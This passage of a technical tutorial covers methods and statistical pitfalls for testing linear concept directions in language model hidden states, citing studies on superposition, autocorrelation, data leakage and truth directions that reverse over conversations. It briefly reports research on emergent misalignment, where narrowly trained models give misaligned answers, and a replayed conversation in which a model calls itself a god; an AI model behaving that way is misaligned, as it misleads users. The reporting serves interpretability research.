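$$s(h) = \frac{\|U^\top h\|}{\|h\|}.$$

For a one-dimensional subspace, this measure equals the absolute value of the cosine similarity. To find the subspace, a researcher can average the hidden states for each value of the concept, subtract the overall average from each, and run principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these averages vary most.

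The score is never negative, so its chance level is above zero. Each of a random unit vector's $k$ coordinates within the subspace has an average square of $1/d$, so the squared score averages $k/d$ and a typical score is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.022 for a plane and 0.038 for a six-dimensional subspace. Adding dimensions to the subspace can only raise the score, so a fair baseline must have the same number of dimensions.

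In the weekday example, the plane holds 4% of the squared length, so the score is 0.20, about nine times the chance level for a random plane. But random planes are a weak baseline for this score, just as random directions are for the cosine. If the participation ratio is 50, a plane spanned by directions drawn from the hidden states would typically also score about $\sqrt{2/50} = 0.20$. A plane built from shuffled labels is a better baseline.

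All seven days also have the same score because they lie at the same distance from the center. The score can help detect that a text mentions a day, but not which one. Identifying the day requires the two coordinates, or a linear probe trained to predict them on held-out texts.

### Values along a curve

For a concept with many ordered values, such as a year, the values may trace out a curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, asked what cosine similarity measures in this case. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them. They assume that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value, and that the cosine between nearby values depends only on their distance $\delta$:

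$$\cos(\phi(z), \phi(z')) = g(\delta^2), \qquad g'(0) < 0,$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the unit vector for the value $z$.

A vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so for a short distance $\delta$ between values, the cosine is about $1 + g'(0)\,\delta^2$. Two unit vectors with cosine $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so these vectors are about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;\delta$ apart. Adding up short steps gives every path along the curve a length of $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the corresponding distance between values. On a circle, where $\cos\delta \approx 1 - \delta^2/2$, this factor is 1 and the path length is the angle.

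The result concerns path lengths, so it doesn't justify inferring the distance between two values from their cosine similarity alone. Nearby values must have high cosine similarity, but the curve can bend back on itself, so two distant values may have a higher cosine similarity than two that are moderately far apart.

Modell and colleagues checked their assumptions on twentieth-century years in GPT-2. The years fell along the curve in almost perfect calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But recent years were further apart, so distance along the curve was not proportional to the number of years between two dates. When they measured time as the logarithm of 2019 minus the year (GPT-2 came out in 2019), distances along the curve and distances in time had a correlation of 0.99. They chose this scale after calendar years had failed to fit, so the result is weaker evidence than a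 successful prediction would have been.

Curvature may be useful to a model because the next layer starts with a linear step. If a model stores a number $z$ only as $z$, any linear function of it rises or falls steadily or stays constant. If the model stores $(z, z^2)$, which traces a curve in a plane, then $z - z^2$ is a linear function of the two stored coordinates and peaks at $z = 0.5$, so the next layer's linear step can detect values near 0.5.

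The line-break study found a curve of this kind in a more recent model. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states at each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance between them. A linear probe still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, meaning that it explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. An accurate linear probe therefore doesn't show that the values lie on a line.

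The cosines between the averages also had a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Similar counts had positive cosines, counts further apart had negative ones, and counts further apart still had positive ones again. They explain this as the result of squeezing many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. As an illustration, take values arranged in a loop and stored in five equally weighted dimensions: a constant, and a sine and a cosine at each of two frequencies. The cosine between two values at angle $\theta$ is then

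$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}.$$

The cosine between two values is −0.2 when they are a third of the way around the loop from each other, but +0.2 when they are on opposite sides. A moderately high cosine with a direction built from 40-character lines could therefore come from a line of a very different length.

Points on the curve between the observed values may not mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this for the days of the week in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. Neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, close to the 51.4 degrees of an evenly spaced circle. If the circle represented time continuously, "late on Monday" should lie partway to Tuesday. Gupta et al. tried 22 clock times on each day, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, clock times moved the hidden state by at most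 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far.

They also moved the hidden state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers and the output. Most of the change came from steps between days rather than near them, as if the model had seven separate states. In hidden states from web text, they found clusters around the seven days but little in between. A cosine halfway between the values for Monday and Tuesday is therefore better explained as noise than as Monday evening. This doesn't contradict Modell and colleagues, whose framework allows concepts with separate values, but their result about paths doesn't apply if no continuous path connects one day to the next.

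Unlike time, uncertainty about the day in a prompt ("usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday") mainly affected the hidden state's distance from the center rather than its angle. The subspace score could therefore reflect how strongly the context favors a day, which the angle alone would not capture.

### Stored along a direction but not readable along one

In all these cases, some linear function of the hidden state recovers a suitable version of the concept. But a model can add the same vector whenever a concept is present even though no linear function can recover that concept. Suppose a hidden state has one dimension and contains three yes-or-no concepts as $h = f_1 + 2f_2 + 4f_3$. Every combination gives a different number from 0 to 7, and $f_1$ is present exactly when the number is odd, but no cut-off separates odd numbers from even ones. If all eight combinations are equally common,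 the AUC for $f_1$ is only 0.625.

This example depends on unrealistic precision, since a little noise would make odd and even numbers indistinguishable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* examines the problem more generally by asking how many dimensions $d$ a model needs to store $m$ features when at most $k$ are active at once. If the reader of the hidden state can use a non-linear method, then

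$$d = O\!\left(k \log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

dimensions are enough to recover every feature exactly. (The $O$ means "at most a constant times".) If each feature must be readable by a linear function with an error below $\varepsilon$, then $O_\varepsilon(k^2 \log m)$ dimensions are enough, and at least

$$d = \Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

are necessary, again up to a constant, which now depends on $\varepsilon$. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the requirement for non-linear reading but roughly quadruples it for linear reading.

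The square comes from interference. A linear readout for one feature also picks up a little of each other active feature. In the worst case, all $k$ contributions have the same sign, so each must be smaller than about $\varepsilon/k$. The overlaps between random directions shrink only as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so making them $k$ times smaller takes $k^2$ times as many dimensions. The paper proves that no better arrangement of directions avoids most of this increase in dimensions. The lower bound also holds when features are either present or absent and the readout only has to classify them correctly with a threshold.

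However, these guarantees cover every possible combination of features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that about $k \log m$ dimensions are enough if the readout only has to work with high probability on a given input. Contributions with random signs partly cancel, so their sum grows as $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$.

The difference is large at realistic sizes. For 100,000 features with 20 active, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the worst-case construction uses about 88,000 dimensions, while Vompa's formula gives about 2,700 without noise. A model with 4,096 dimensions exceeds the second figure but not the first. Both figures are sufficient rather than necessary, so fewer dimensions may be enough. Vompa's calculation also assumes random feature directions, but a model may give similar directions to features that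 often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December".

Interference is therefore a possible explanation for a failed test, but the theory doesn't make it the default explanation. The wrong measure can also easily overstate interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with two features in one dimension, $h = f_1 - f_2$, each present independently with probability $p$. The best linear prediction of either feature has an $R^2$ of 0.5, however rare the features are. A decoder that sets negative values to zero reaches an $R^2$ of $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is 0.99 when $p$ is 1%.

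Shi and colleagues are right that a low linear-probe score doesn't show that a feature is absent. But a cut-off of $h > 0.5$ misclassifies $f_1$ only when both features are present, which happens once in 10,000 cases, and the AUC is 0.995. So $f_1$ would pass a cosine test scored by AUC. A low $R^2$ for a yes-or-no concept is a reason to check the AUC before looking for a non-linear encoding.

### Telling the explanations apart

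A non-linear probe won't distinguish these explanations, because it could succeed under any of them. In Othello, for example, it could compute a piece's color from its owner and whose turn it is. Comparing pairs of texts is more informative. The researcher writes pairs that differ only in the concept, subtracts one hidden state from the other within each pair, and computes the cosines between the difference vectors. Single differences are noisy, so it helps to average them over many pairs of the same kind before computing the cosines.

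If the model adds a fixed vector for a concept, changing only that concept shifts the activations in the same direction, whatever else the text contains. In the Othello example, changing a piece from white to black shifts them in opposite directions on black's and white's turns. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, and −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday.

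In a similar design, Gupta and colleagues took web excerpts ending in a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the context shifted all seven hidden states together but did not rotate them around the circle, so subtracting within a context removed most of the context's effect.

| Explanation | Difference vectors between paired texts | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
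| Wrong framing | Agree within each group of texts but point in opposite directions between groups | Relabel the concept and train a new linear probe |
| Several dimensions | Turn as the value changes, within a small subspace | Train a linear probe with two or more outputs |
| A curve | Turn gradually along an ordered scale | Plot the cosines between average hidden states against the difference in value |
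| Stored but not linearly readable | Agree across all texts, although linear probes fail | Check whether linear probes do better on texts with fewer other concepts |

The days of the week fit two rows because a circle is a curve and also needs two dimensions. The cosine test depends on how many dimensions the average hidden states span and whether any texts fall between those averages.

The last row needs the most care because a linear probe can also fail for lack of training data. If interference is the cause, accuracy should fall as texts express more concepts at once, even with plenty of data. But longer and more complicated texts are harder for other reasons, so the texts compared should have the same length and topic.

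## Why tokens and turns are not independent observations

A cosine test usually yields thousands of scores from a few texts. Scoring every token of 20 conversations, each 500 tokens long, gives 10,000 cosines, and an ordinary significance test treats these as 10,000 independent observations. But the tokens of one conversation share a topic, a language and a writing style, all of which can affect the score, so the 10,000 cosines may carry no more information than 100 independent ones. The test can therefore give a tiny p-value for a difference that depends only on which conversations the researcher happened to collect.

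### Why nearby hidden states are alike

Two tokens ten positions apart have almost the same text before them. Attention copies information from that text into both hidden states, and much of it, such as the topic or the language, stays the same for long stretches. The two hidden states therefore have a lot in common even if the tokens are quite different.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured this resemblance in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using samples from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. They computed the cosine similarity between activations at evenly spaced tokens and those 5 to 20 positions earlier. For comparison, they built a stationary surrogate, in which similarity depends only on the distance between tokens, by replacing the values at each distance with their average. The real values at a given distance differed noticeably between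 parts of a text, so a single autocorrelation figure for a whole conversation averages over positions where the similarity may differ.

They also measured how well context explains each hidden state, by subtracting the mean and projecting the result onto the subspace spanned by the hidden states of the preceding tokens. With 500 preceding tokens, the projection explained up to 80% of the variance, while a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space would capture only about 12%. Some of the gap reflects anisotropy, though, because 500 hidden states from an unrelated text would also span the directions in which hidden states generally vary most.

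In the same models, the effective number of dimensions rose steadily with token position. This number was estimated across texts at one position at a time, using a formula close to the participation ratio. Cosines that arise by chance should therefore spread less widely for late tokens than for early ones, so a null distribution built from the openings of texts would be too wide for their endings.

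In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) propose that correlations last much longer than a phrase because deeper layers encode more abstract properties, which govern longer stretches of text, and the model keeps encoding each property in the same direction for as long as it applies. They first tested this on artificial sentences of 32 symbols, generated from a tree of hidden variables that each governed a block of 2, 4, 8 or more symbols. In the fourth layer of a small transformer trained on these sentences, the correlation between hidden states fell in steps, by a factor of 7 between distances of 3 and 4 symbols and by a factor of 13 between 7 and 8, where the blocks of two hidden variables ended.

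In real text the hidden variables are unknown, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used the features that sparse autoencoders had learned for five language models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They counted how many tokens in a row each feature stayed active. In deeper layers, features stayed active for longer, and correlations between hidden states also lasted longer. Removing one long-lived feature from the hidden states lowered the autocorrelation within its active stretch by 3% to 13%, while removing a feature that was active only briefly changed it by less than 1%. Some drop is almost guaranteed, because two vectors that share a component must become less similar when one of them loses it. The size of the drop is more informative, and suggests that no single feature accounts for most of the similarity between hidden states.

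In the shallowest layers of these models, the correlation faded within a few tokens. In the deepest layers, it fell at first and then stayed level across the whole context. This plateau disappeared when Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted each text's average hidden state from its hidden states, so it came from an offset shared by all the tokens of a text. Such an offset distorts a significance test far more than a correlation that fades.

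These figures are for whole hidden states, and the scores along a single direction may behave differently. The correlation between whole vectors is an average over all directions, weighted by how much the hidden states vary along each, so a concept direction with 0.1% of the variance barely affects it. Scores would stay almost constant through a conversation if the direction tracks the language of the text, but would change at nearly every token if it tracks punctuation, so a researcher has to compute the autocorrelation of the scores themselves.

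### Effective sample size

Suppose that the scores in a conversation of $m$ tokens have variance $\sigma^2$, and that scores $\tau$ tokens apart have correlation $\rho_\tau$. The variance of their average is the sum of all the pairwise covariances, divided by $m^2$. There are $m$ terms that pair a token with itself and $2(m-\tau)$ terms that pair tokens at distance $\tau$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + 2\sum_{\tau=1}^{m-1}\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{m}\Big)\rho_\tau\right].$$

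Without correlation, the bracketed term equals 1, which gives the usual formula. If the conversations are independent of each other and equally long, the effective sample size is the total number of tokens divided by the bracketed term.

The result depends heavily on how the correlation changes with distance. If the correlation decays geometrically, so that $\rho_\tau = \rho^\tau$, the bracket is close to $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ for long conversations. If the correlation is the same at every distance, as it would be with a shared offset, the bracket is exactly $1+(m-1)\rho$. The table shows the results of both formulas for 10,000 tokens from 20 conversations.

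| Correlation within a conversation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 0.2 between neighbours, then fading | 6,667 |
| 0.9 between neighbours, then fading | 526 |
| 0.05 at every distance | 385 |
| 0.2 at every distance | 99 |

A constant correlation of 0.05, though hard to notice in a plot, therefore reduces the effective sample size more than a fading correlation that starts at 0.9. The correlation between neighbouring tokens is a poor guide to the effective sample size unless the researcher also checks whether the correlation reaches zero at long distances. A simple way to estimate the constant part is to take the variance between conversation averages, subtract what token noise contributes to it, and divide by the total variance.

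Suppose ten of the 20 conversations are polite, ten are not, and the constant correlation is 0.2. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' mean scores would be 0.02 standard deviations if the tokens were independent, but it is actually 0.2 standard deviations. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is therefore only half a standard error from zero, though it would appear to be five standard errors away if the tokens were treated as independent. Using 99 as the sample size still slightly overstates the precision, because the researcher has to estimate the variation between conversations from just 20 of them. A t-test on the conversation averages has 18 degrees of freedom, whereas one on 99 independent observations would have 97.

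Longer conversations hardly help, because as $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of 100, the number of conversations divided by $\rho$. Scoring only 50 tokens in each of the 20 conversations gives an effective sample size of 93. Scoring 50 tokens in each of 200 conversations takes the same 10,000 scores as the original design and gives an effective sample size of 926.

### False peaks

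Differences in average cosine between conversations can also produce a histogram with two peaks. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to the concept, conversation averages follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and tokens scatter around their own conversation's average with a standard deviation of 0.03. A researcher collects four conversations of 2,500 tokens each, whose averages happen to be 0.10, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.22. The pooled histogram has peaks near 0.11 and 0.21, and the valley between them is about 43% lower than the peaks.

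The dip test from the section on two-peaked distributions will give a highly significant result here. The dip is about 0.02, while 10,000 independent scores from a single-peaked distribution would give a dip above roughly 0.005 only 5% of the time. These 10,000 scores do have two peaks, but the population of conversations has one, so the test result does not generalize to it. With 200 conversations of 50 tokens each, the conversation averages would fill the gap between the peaks, and the histogram would be a single hump with a standard deviation of about 0.058.

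Producing false peaks in a histogram takes larger offsets between conversations than producing false significance does. Two equally long conversations produce two peaks if their averages are more than two within-conversation standard deviations apart. If the averages are normally distributed, the chance of this is about 0.5% when the constant correlation is 0.2 (already enough to invalidate a p-value), 16% when it is 0.5, and 48% when it is 0.8.

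Colouring the histogram by conversation usually shows whether offsets between conversations created the peaks. If each conversation contributes to both peaks, they did not. If each conversation falls in only one peak, the researcher needs many more conversations to interpret the number of peaks. The researcher can still use the dip test by replacing its usual comparison with simulated data that have the same number of conversations, the same number of tokens in each, and conversation averages drawn from a distribution with one peak.

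### Turns in real conversations

Averaging the scores over each conversation turn reduces the number of observations but doesn't make them independent. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) studied 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots, with 11,639 turns. Schessl computed 66 metrics for each turn, most of them from the text or from text embeddings, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to label whether the reply was manipulative, along with two other properties.

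The average correlation between neighbouring turns ranged from 0.06 for the distance between successive embeddings to 0.93 for running totals. The metric most like a cosine test, the cosine between a turn's embedding and a fixed reference vector, had a correlation of about 0.55. By the formula for fading correlation, 11,639 turns with that correlation are equivalent to about 3,400 independent observations.

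Schessl first correlated the metrics with the labels over all turns, treating the turns as independent, and found 81 associations that passed a standard correction for multiple testing. He then required each to pass two further tests, one based on the effective sample size and one based on resampling whole conversations. Of the 81, 34 (42%) failed.

An association that fails the stricter tests may still be real. In a separate analysis, Schessl selected associations on 152 conversations and checked them on the other 50. Of the associations that had passed the stricter tests, 57% (25 of 44) were significant again in the same direction, compared with 30% (9 of 30) of those that had failed. Only about one of the 30 would have replicated by chance, so several of them were probably real but too weak to pass in the first sample. The gap between 57% and 30% is not clear evidence for correcting autocorrelation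 in particular, because any stricter test selects stronger associations, which replicate more often.

Autocorrelation also did not predict well which metrics would pass the resampling test. For the manipulation label, all three associations with rolling averages passed, even though the correlation between neighbouring turns was 0.91. Both associations with compression-based metrics failed, although that correlation was only 0.11. This may be because Schessl computed the correlation within each conversation and then averaged it over conversations, which leaves out differences in average level between conversations. Only the resampling test can detect those differences.

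The study is also a preprint by one independent researcher. Its metrics come from text rather than from a chatbot's hidden states, so 42% is not an estimate for cosine tests. A more serious limit is that the 202 conversations come from only five users. If each user has a characteristic style, conversations by the same user are not independent either, and the study has five independent groups rather than 202. Still, the general complaint seems well founded, since 26 of the roughly 30 papers with turn-level statistics that Schessl surveyed did not account for dependence between turns.

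### When the label also has a memory

Schessl illustrates the correction with 200 turns, a metric whose neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.8, and a correlation of 0.15 between the metric and a yes-or-no label. If the turns were independent, this would give $t = 2.14$ and $p = 0.034$. The corrected sample size is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = 200 \times \frac{1-0.8}{1+0.8} \approx 22,$$

which gives $t = 0.68$ and $p = 0.51$.

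This formula is correct for the average of one series, but a correlation involves two. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be unrelated series with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sample correlation is approximately the average of the products $x_t y_t$. The correlation between two such products at distance $\tau$ is $\rho_x(\tau)\,\rho_y(\tau)$, so the earlier derivation applies with this product in place of $\rho_\tau$. If both correlations fade geometrically from $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$,

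$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho_x\rho_y}{1+\rho_x\rho_y}.$$

If the label's autocorrelation is also 0.8, the product of the two autocorrelations is 0.64. The effective sample size is then 44, twice the figure above, and the p-value is about 0.33. With a label autocorrelation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 86 and the p-value is about 0.17. The single-series formula is the limit where the label hardly ever changes. The example's conclusion is still fairly safe, because the p-value stays above 0.05 unless the label's autocorrelation is below about 0.1.

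Schessl also argues that the correction doesn't depend on the labels, and that an uncorrected test would give false positives about 70% of the time for the most autocorrelated metrics even if labels were drawn at random for each turn. But labels drawn independently for each turn have zero autocorrelation, so the product is zero and the uncorrected test gives false positives at close to its nominal rate of 5%. Dependence between scores raises the false positive rate only when the labels are dependent too. In cosine tests they usually are, because researchers tend to label whole texts.

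Smoothing a metric over turns can strengthen its correlation with a label while making neighbouring values more dependent on each other. When Schessl replaced his strongest metric with a weighted average over recent turns, its correlation with the label rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but the correlation between neighbouring values rose from 0.06 to 0.70. Correcting for this dependence widened the smoothed metric's 95% interval from 0.142–0.178 to 0.118–0.202. The corrected interval still excludes zero, but it is more than twice as wide. The same caution applies to cosine scores averaged over a sliding window of tokens.

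### Resampling whole conversations

The cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval without modeling the correlation. The researcher draws $k$ conversations at random, with replacement, from the $k$ in the dataset, keeps all the tokens from each draw, and recomputes the statistic, such as the AUC. After about 2,000 repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual tokens instead would break up the conversations and make the interval far too narrow.

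How much resampling by cluster changes a confidence interval depends on how many observations share a cluster. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) scored claims from short biographies and resampled by the person described. The 67 positive claims came from 63 people, so few were about the same person, and one AUC interval was 0.866 to 0.939 with clustering and 0.863 to 0.940 without.

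*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf drew 50 answers to each of eight main questions and four to each question in a wider set. He used the question as the unit of analysis because answers to the same question are correlated. In one experiment, the trained model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. If the 2,100 answers had been independent, the interval would have been about 25.8% to 29.6%. About 170 independent answers would give an interval as wide as the one he reported.

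The cluster bootstrap understates uncertainty when there are few conversations, because a small sample rarely covers the full range of variation between them. For a simple average, its interval is about 9% too narrow with 20 conversations and more than a third too narrow with five. With very few conversations, plotting each one separately is more honest than reporting an interval.

The number of conversations also limits a permutation test that shuffles labels between whole conversations. With ten polite and ten other conversations, there are 184,756 ways to assign the labels, which is plenty. With three of each, there are only 20, so even perfect separation can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.05, however many tokens the conversations contain.

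A narrow bootstrap interval also doesn't show that the direction is special. One of Yen's comparisons was between 108 claims in which the model corrected a false date and 62 in which it copied the false date. A probe trained on other data had an AUC of 0.84 at layer 25, with an interval of 0.77 to 0.91, but the best 2.5% of random directions at that layer also reached 0.91 or more. A cosine test needs both the interval, which covers variation between people in the sample, and the random directions, which show how easily an arbitrary vector separates the two kinds of claim.

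### Comparing within a conversation

If politeness varies within each conversation, the researcher can subtract the average score of the other tokens from the average score of the polite ones in each conversation, then test whether these differences average zero across conversations. The subtraction removes any offset shared by all the scores in a conversation, such as one caused by its language, so the test doesn't have to allow for it.

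The gain can be large. In the earlier example with a constant correlation of 0.2, if half the tokens in every conversation are polite and scores are otherwise independent, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.2 standard deviations to 0.018. This is slightly smaller than the 0.02 for 10,000 independent tokens, because subtracting within conversations removes the variance between conversations. In practice the gain will be smaller, since polite tokens come in runs and neighbouring scores are still correlated, and the effect of politeness may differ between conversations.

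Attention can carry information from a polite turn into later tokens, so tokens labelled "not polite" may score high and shrink the measured difference. Subtraction can't remove this bias. If politeness is concentrated in greetings, comparing polite turns with the others also partly compares early tokens with late ones, whose hidden states differ in other ways. Matching turns by position helps, as long as the direction represents the same thing throughout the conversation.

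For a shuffled baseline, the researcher can shift the labels along the conversation by a random number of tokens, moving those that run off the end to the beginning. This breaks their alignment with the scores but preserves runs of identical labels, except where the ends meet. Shuffling labels token by token would destroy the runs and underestimate how large a difference can arise by chance.

None of this works if the label is the same throughout each conversation, because subtracting the conversation average would then remove the concept along with everything else that stays constant.

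### Leakage between training and test data

Dependence can also make a test on held-out data misleading. If we label ten of the 20 conversations "polite" at random, the labels are unrelated to politeness, but the difference in means between the two groups will still include the offsets of those particular conversations. If a random half of the tokens in every conversation then goes into the test set, the test tokens have the same offsets, so the direction appears to work on new data.

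With 5,000 independent tokens per class and a participation ratio of 100, the earlier formula $\sqrt{2d/n}$ gives a false gap of only 0.2 standard deviations. But the offsets average out only over the ten conversations in each class. If they account for 20% of the variance and vary along the same directions as the hidden states in general, the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 100}{10}} = 2$$

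standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. Because the gap comes from offsets that training and test tokens share, it appears in the test set too. On new conversations, the same direction would have an AUC of 0.5 on average.

The remedy is a grouped split, which puts all the tokens of a conversation in either the training set or the test set. The group should be the largest unit whose members share something irrelevant to the concept. This unit may be a user, a source document or a prompt template rather than a single conversation. The test set also needs enough groups, because an AUC computed on 5,000 tokens from two conversations mostly compares those two conversations.

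Leakage can also lower a score. Yen trained probes to detect when a text contradicts what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has learned. The data, NQ-Swap, consist of pairs in which one version of a text gives the correct answer to a question and the other gives a false one. Yen first split the 852 hidden states at random, which often put one version of a text in the training set and the other in the test set. At layer 8, the accuracy was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Yen kept both versions in the same set, the accuracy was 0.56.

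The two versions of an NQ-Swap example have nearly the same hidden state but opposite labels, so a probe that has memorised one version as "contradiction" will wrongly give the other the same label. Tokens from a conversation with a single label raise accuracy instead, because their near-copies share the correct answer. An implausibly low accuracy is therefore as good a reason to inspect the split as an implausibly high one. Pairs of polite and rude texts written to build a concept direction have the same structure as NQ-Swap and need the same treatment.

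## How a direction's meaning can change during a conversation

Adding conversations makes an estimate more reliable only if the direction separates the two classes in the same way throughout each conversation. Suppose a direction gives true answers higher scores than false ones in early turns and lower scores in late turns. Pooling the scores over all turns cancels out the separation. Pooling 2,000 conversations then gives the same misleading result as 20, but with a narrower confidence interval.

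### What pooling does to a histogram

Suppose true answers have an average cosine of +0.2 and false answers −0.2 in half the turns, and the signs reverse in the other half. If the scores for each label have a standard deviation of 0.03 within a turn, the two labels are about 13 standard deviations apart at every turn. When the turns are pooled, however, each label has peaks at both +0.2 and −0.2, and the AUC is 0.5. A histogram that combines the labels also has two peaks, so it can look as if the direction separates them in the pooled data. Plotting the labels separately shows that it doesn't, but the plots would look the same if the score tracked language instead of truth, so the researcher could easily discard a direction that separates the labels perfectly at every turn.

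If a share $q$ of the turns is reversed and separation is otherwise perfect, a random true answer beats a random false one with probability $(1-q)^2$ and ties with probability $2q(1-q)$. Counting ties as half gives

$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)^2 + q(1-q) = 1-q .$$

A pooled AUC of 0.7 could therefore come from a direction that separates the classes perfectly but reverses in 30% of turns, or from one with a steady gap of only 0.74 standard deviations between them.

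If the reversal is gradual, the pooled histogram has a single broad hump instead of two peaks. Suppose the average cosine similarity for true answers falls from 0.2 to −0.2 over five turns, in steps of 0.1, while the average for false answers rises from −0.2 to 0.2. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.08 at each turn. The pooled AUC is 0.5, while the AUCs for the individual turns are 0.9998, 0.96, 0.5, 0.04 and 0.0002.

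Pooling turns can also hide a direction that never reverses. If true answers always score 0.1 above false ones, with very little noise, but all scores fall by 0.1 from each turn to the next over five turns, the pooled AUC is only 0.68. Subtracting each turn's average fixes this if every turn has the same mix of labels, but it doesn't fix a reversal.

### A factuality direction that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) observed such reversals in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, which mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with "no". Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation. They appended each question to the conversation twice, once with "Yes" as the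 model's reply and once with "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. They could then score both the true and the false answer to each question, regardless of which one the model would have chosen.

The direction came from a logistic regression trained on generic questions to predict whether an answer was true. Lampinen and colleagues summarised its scores $\phi$ in a margin,

$$\mathrm{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

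where $a_i^+$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the false one. A negative margin means that false answers score higher on average. The regression's offset cancels in the subtraction, leaving only the difference between two projections on the probe's weights. Cosines with the same weights would show the same reversal as long as the paired hidden states have similar lengths.

In the first experiment, the user told the model it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with false answers followed. The direction, trained without any earlier conversation, separated held-out answers cleanly at the start. The separation was much weaker after the first turn, and the margin was negative by the end of the third. A direction for ethical answers also reversed.

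Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this direction tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained the direction on a mixture of empty prompts and opposite-day prompts, labelling answers by their actual truth in both. They tested the new direction on two longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma hadn't produced either conversation, so the researchers replayed them as if it had.

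The margin for generic questions stayed roughly stable in both conversations, while the margin for questions on the conversation's own topic became negative. The accuracy of the model's answers changed in a similar way.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
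| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is more convincing than the consciousness result. For consciousness, the researchers counted it as true that the model has no subjective experience, which is open to debate. Some of the "generic" questions also seem related to the conversation, since accuracy on identity questions in the table fell to 63.3% after the model had called itself a god.

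Who wrote the conversation made little difference. When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin reversed in much the same way. Stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. It hardly changed after the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model. This suggests that mentioning an idea matters less than having the model assert it, although the comparison is imperfect because the stories and conversations differ in more than their framing.

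The changes also reversed quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin a long way back towards the true answers, though not above zero.

The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. The direction also reversed in Qwen3 14B on opposite day, but that model answered the consciousness questions at chance level even with an empty prompt, so the researchers could not test it on the longer conversations. The study shows that a direction can reverse, but it included too few conversations to show how often this happens in ordinary use.

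### Three explanations for a reversal

A negative margin has at least three possible explanations. The model's encoding of the fact may have changed, so that its hidden states now represent the false answer as true. The direction may always have tracked the answer expected in context, which is usually the true one when the prompt is empty. Or the model may still encode the fact, but along a different direction.

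Some directions track truth only in combination with something else. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on the first kind but had an AUC near 0 on the second, because they had learned a combination of truth and the absence of "not". Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both.

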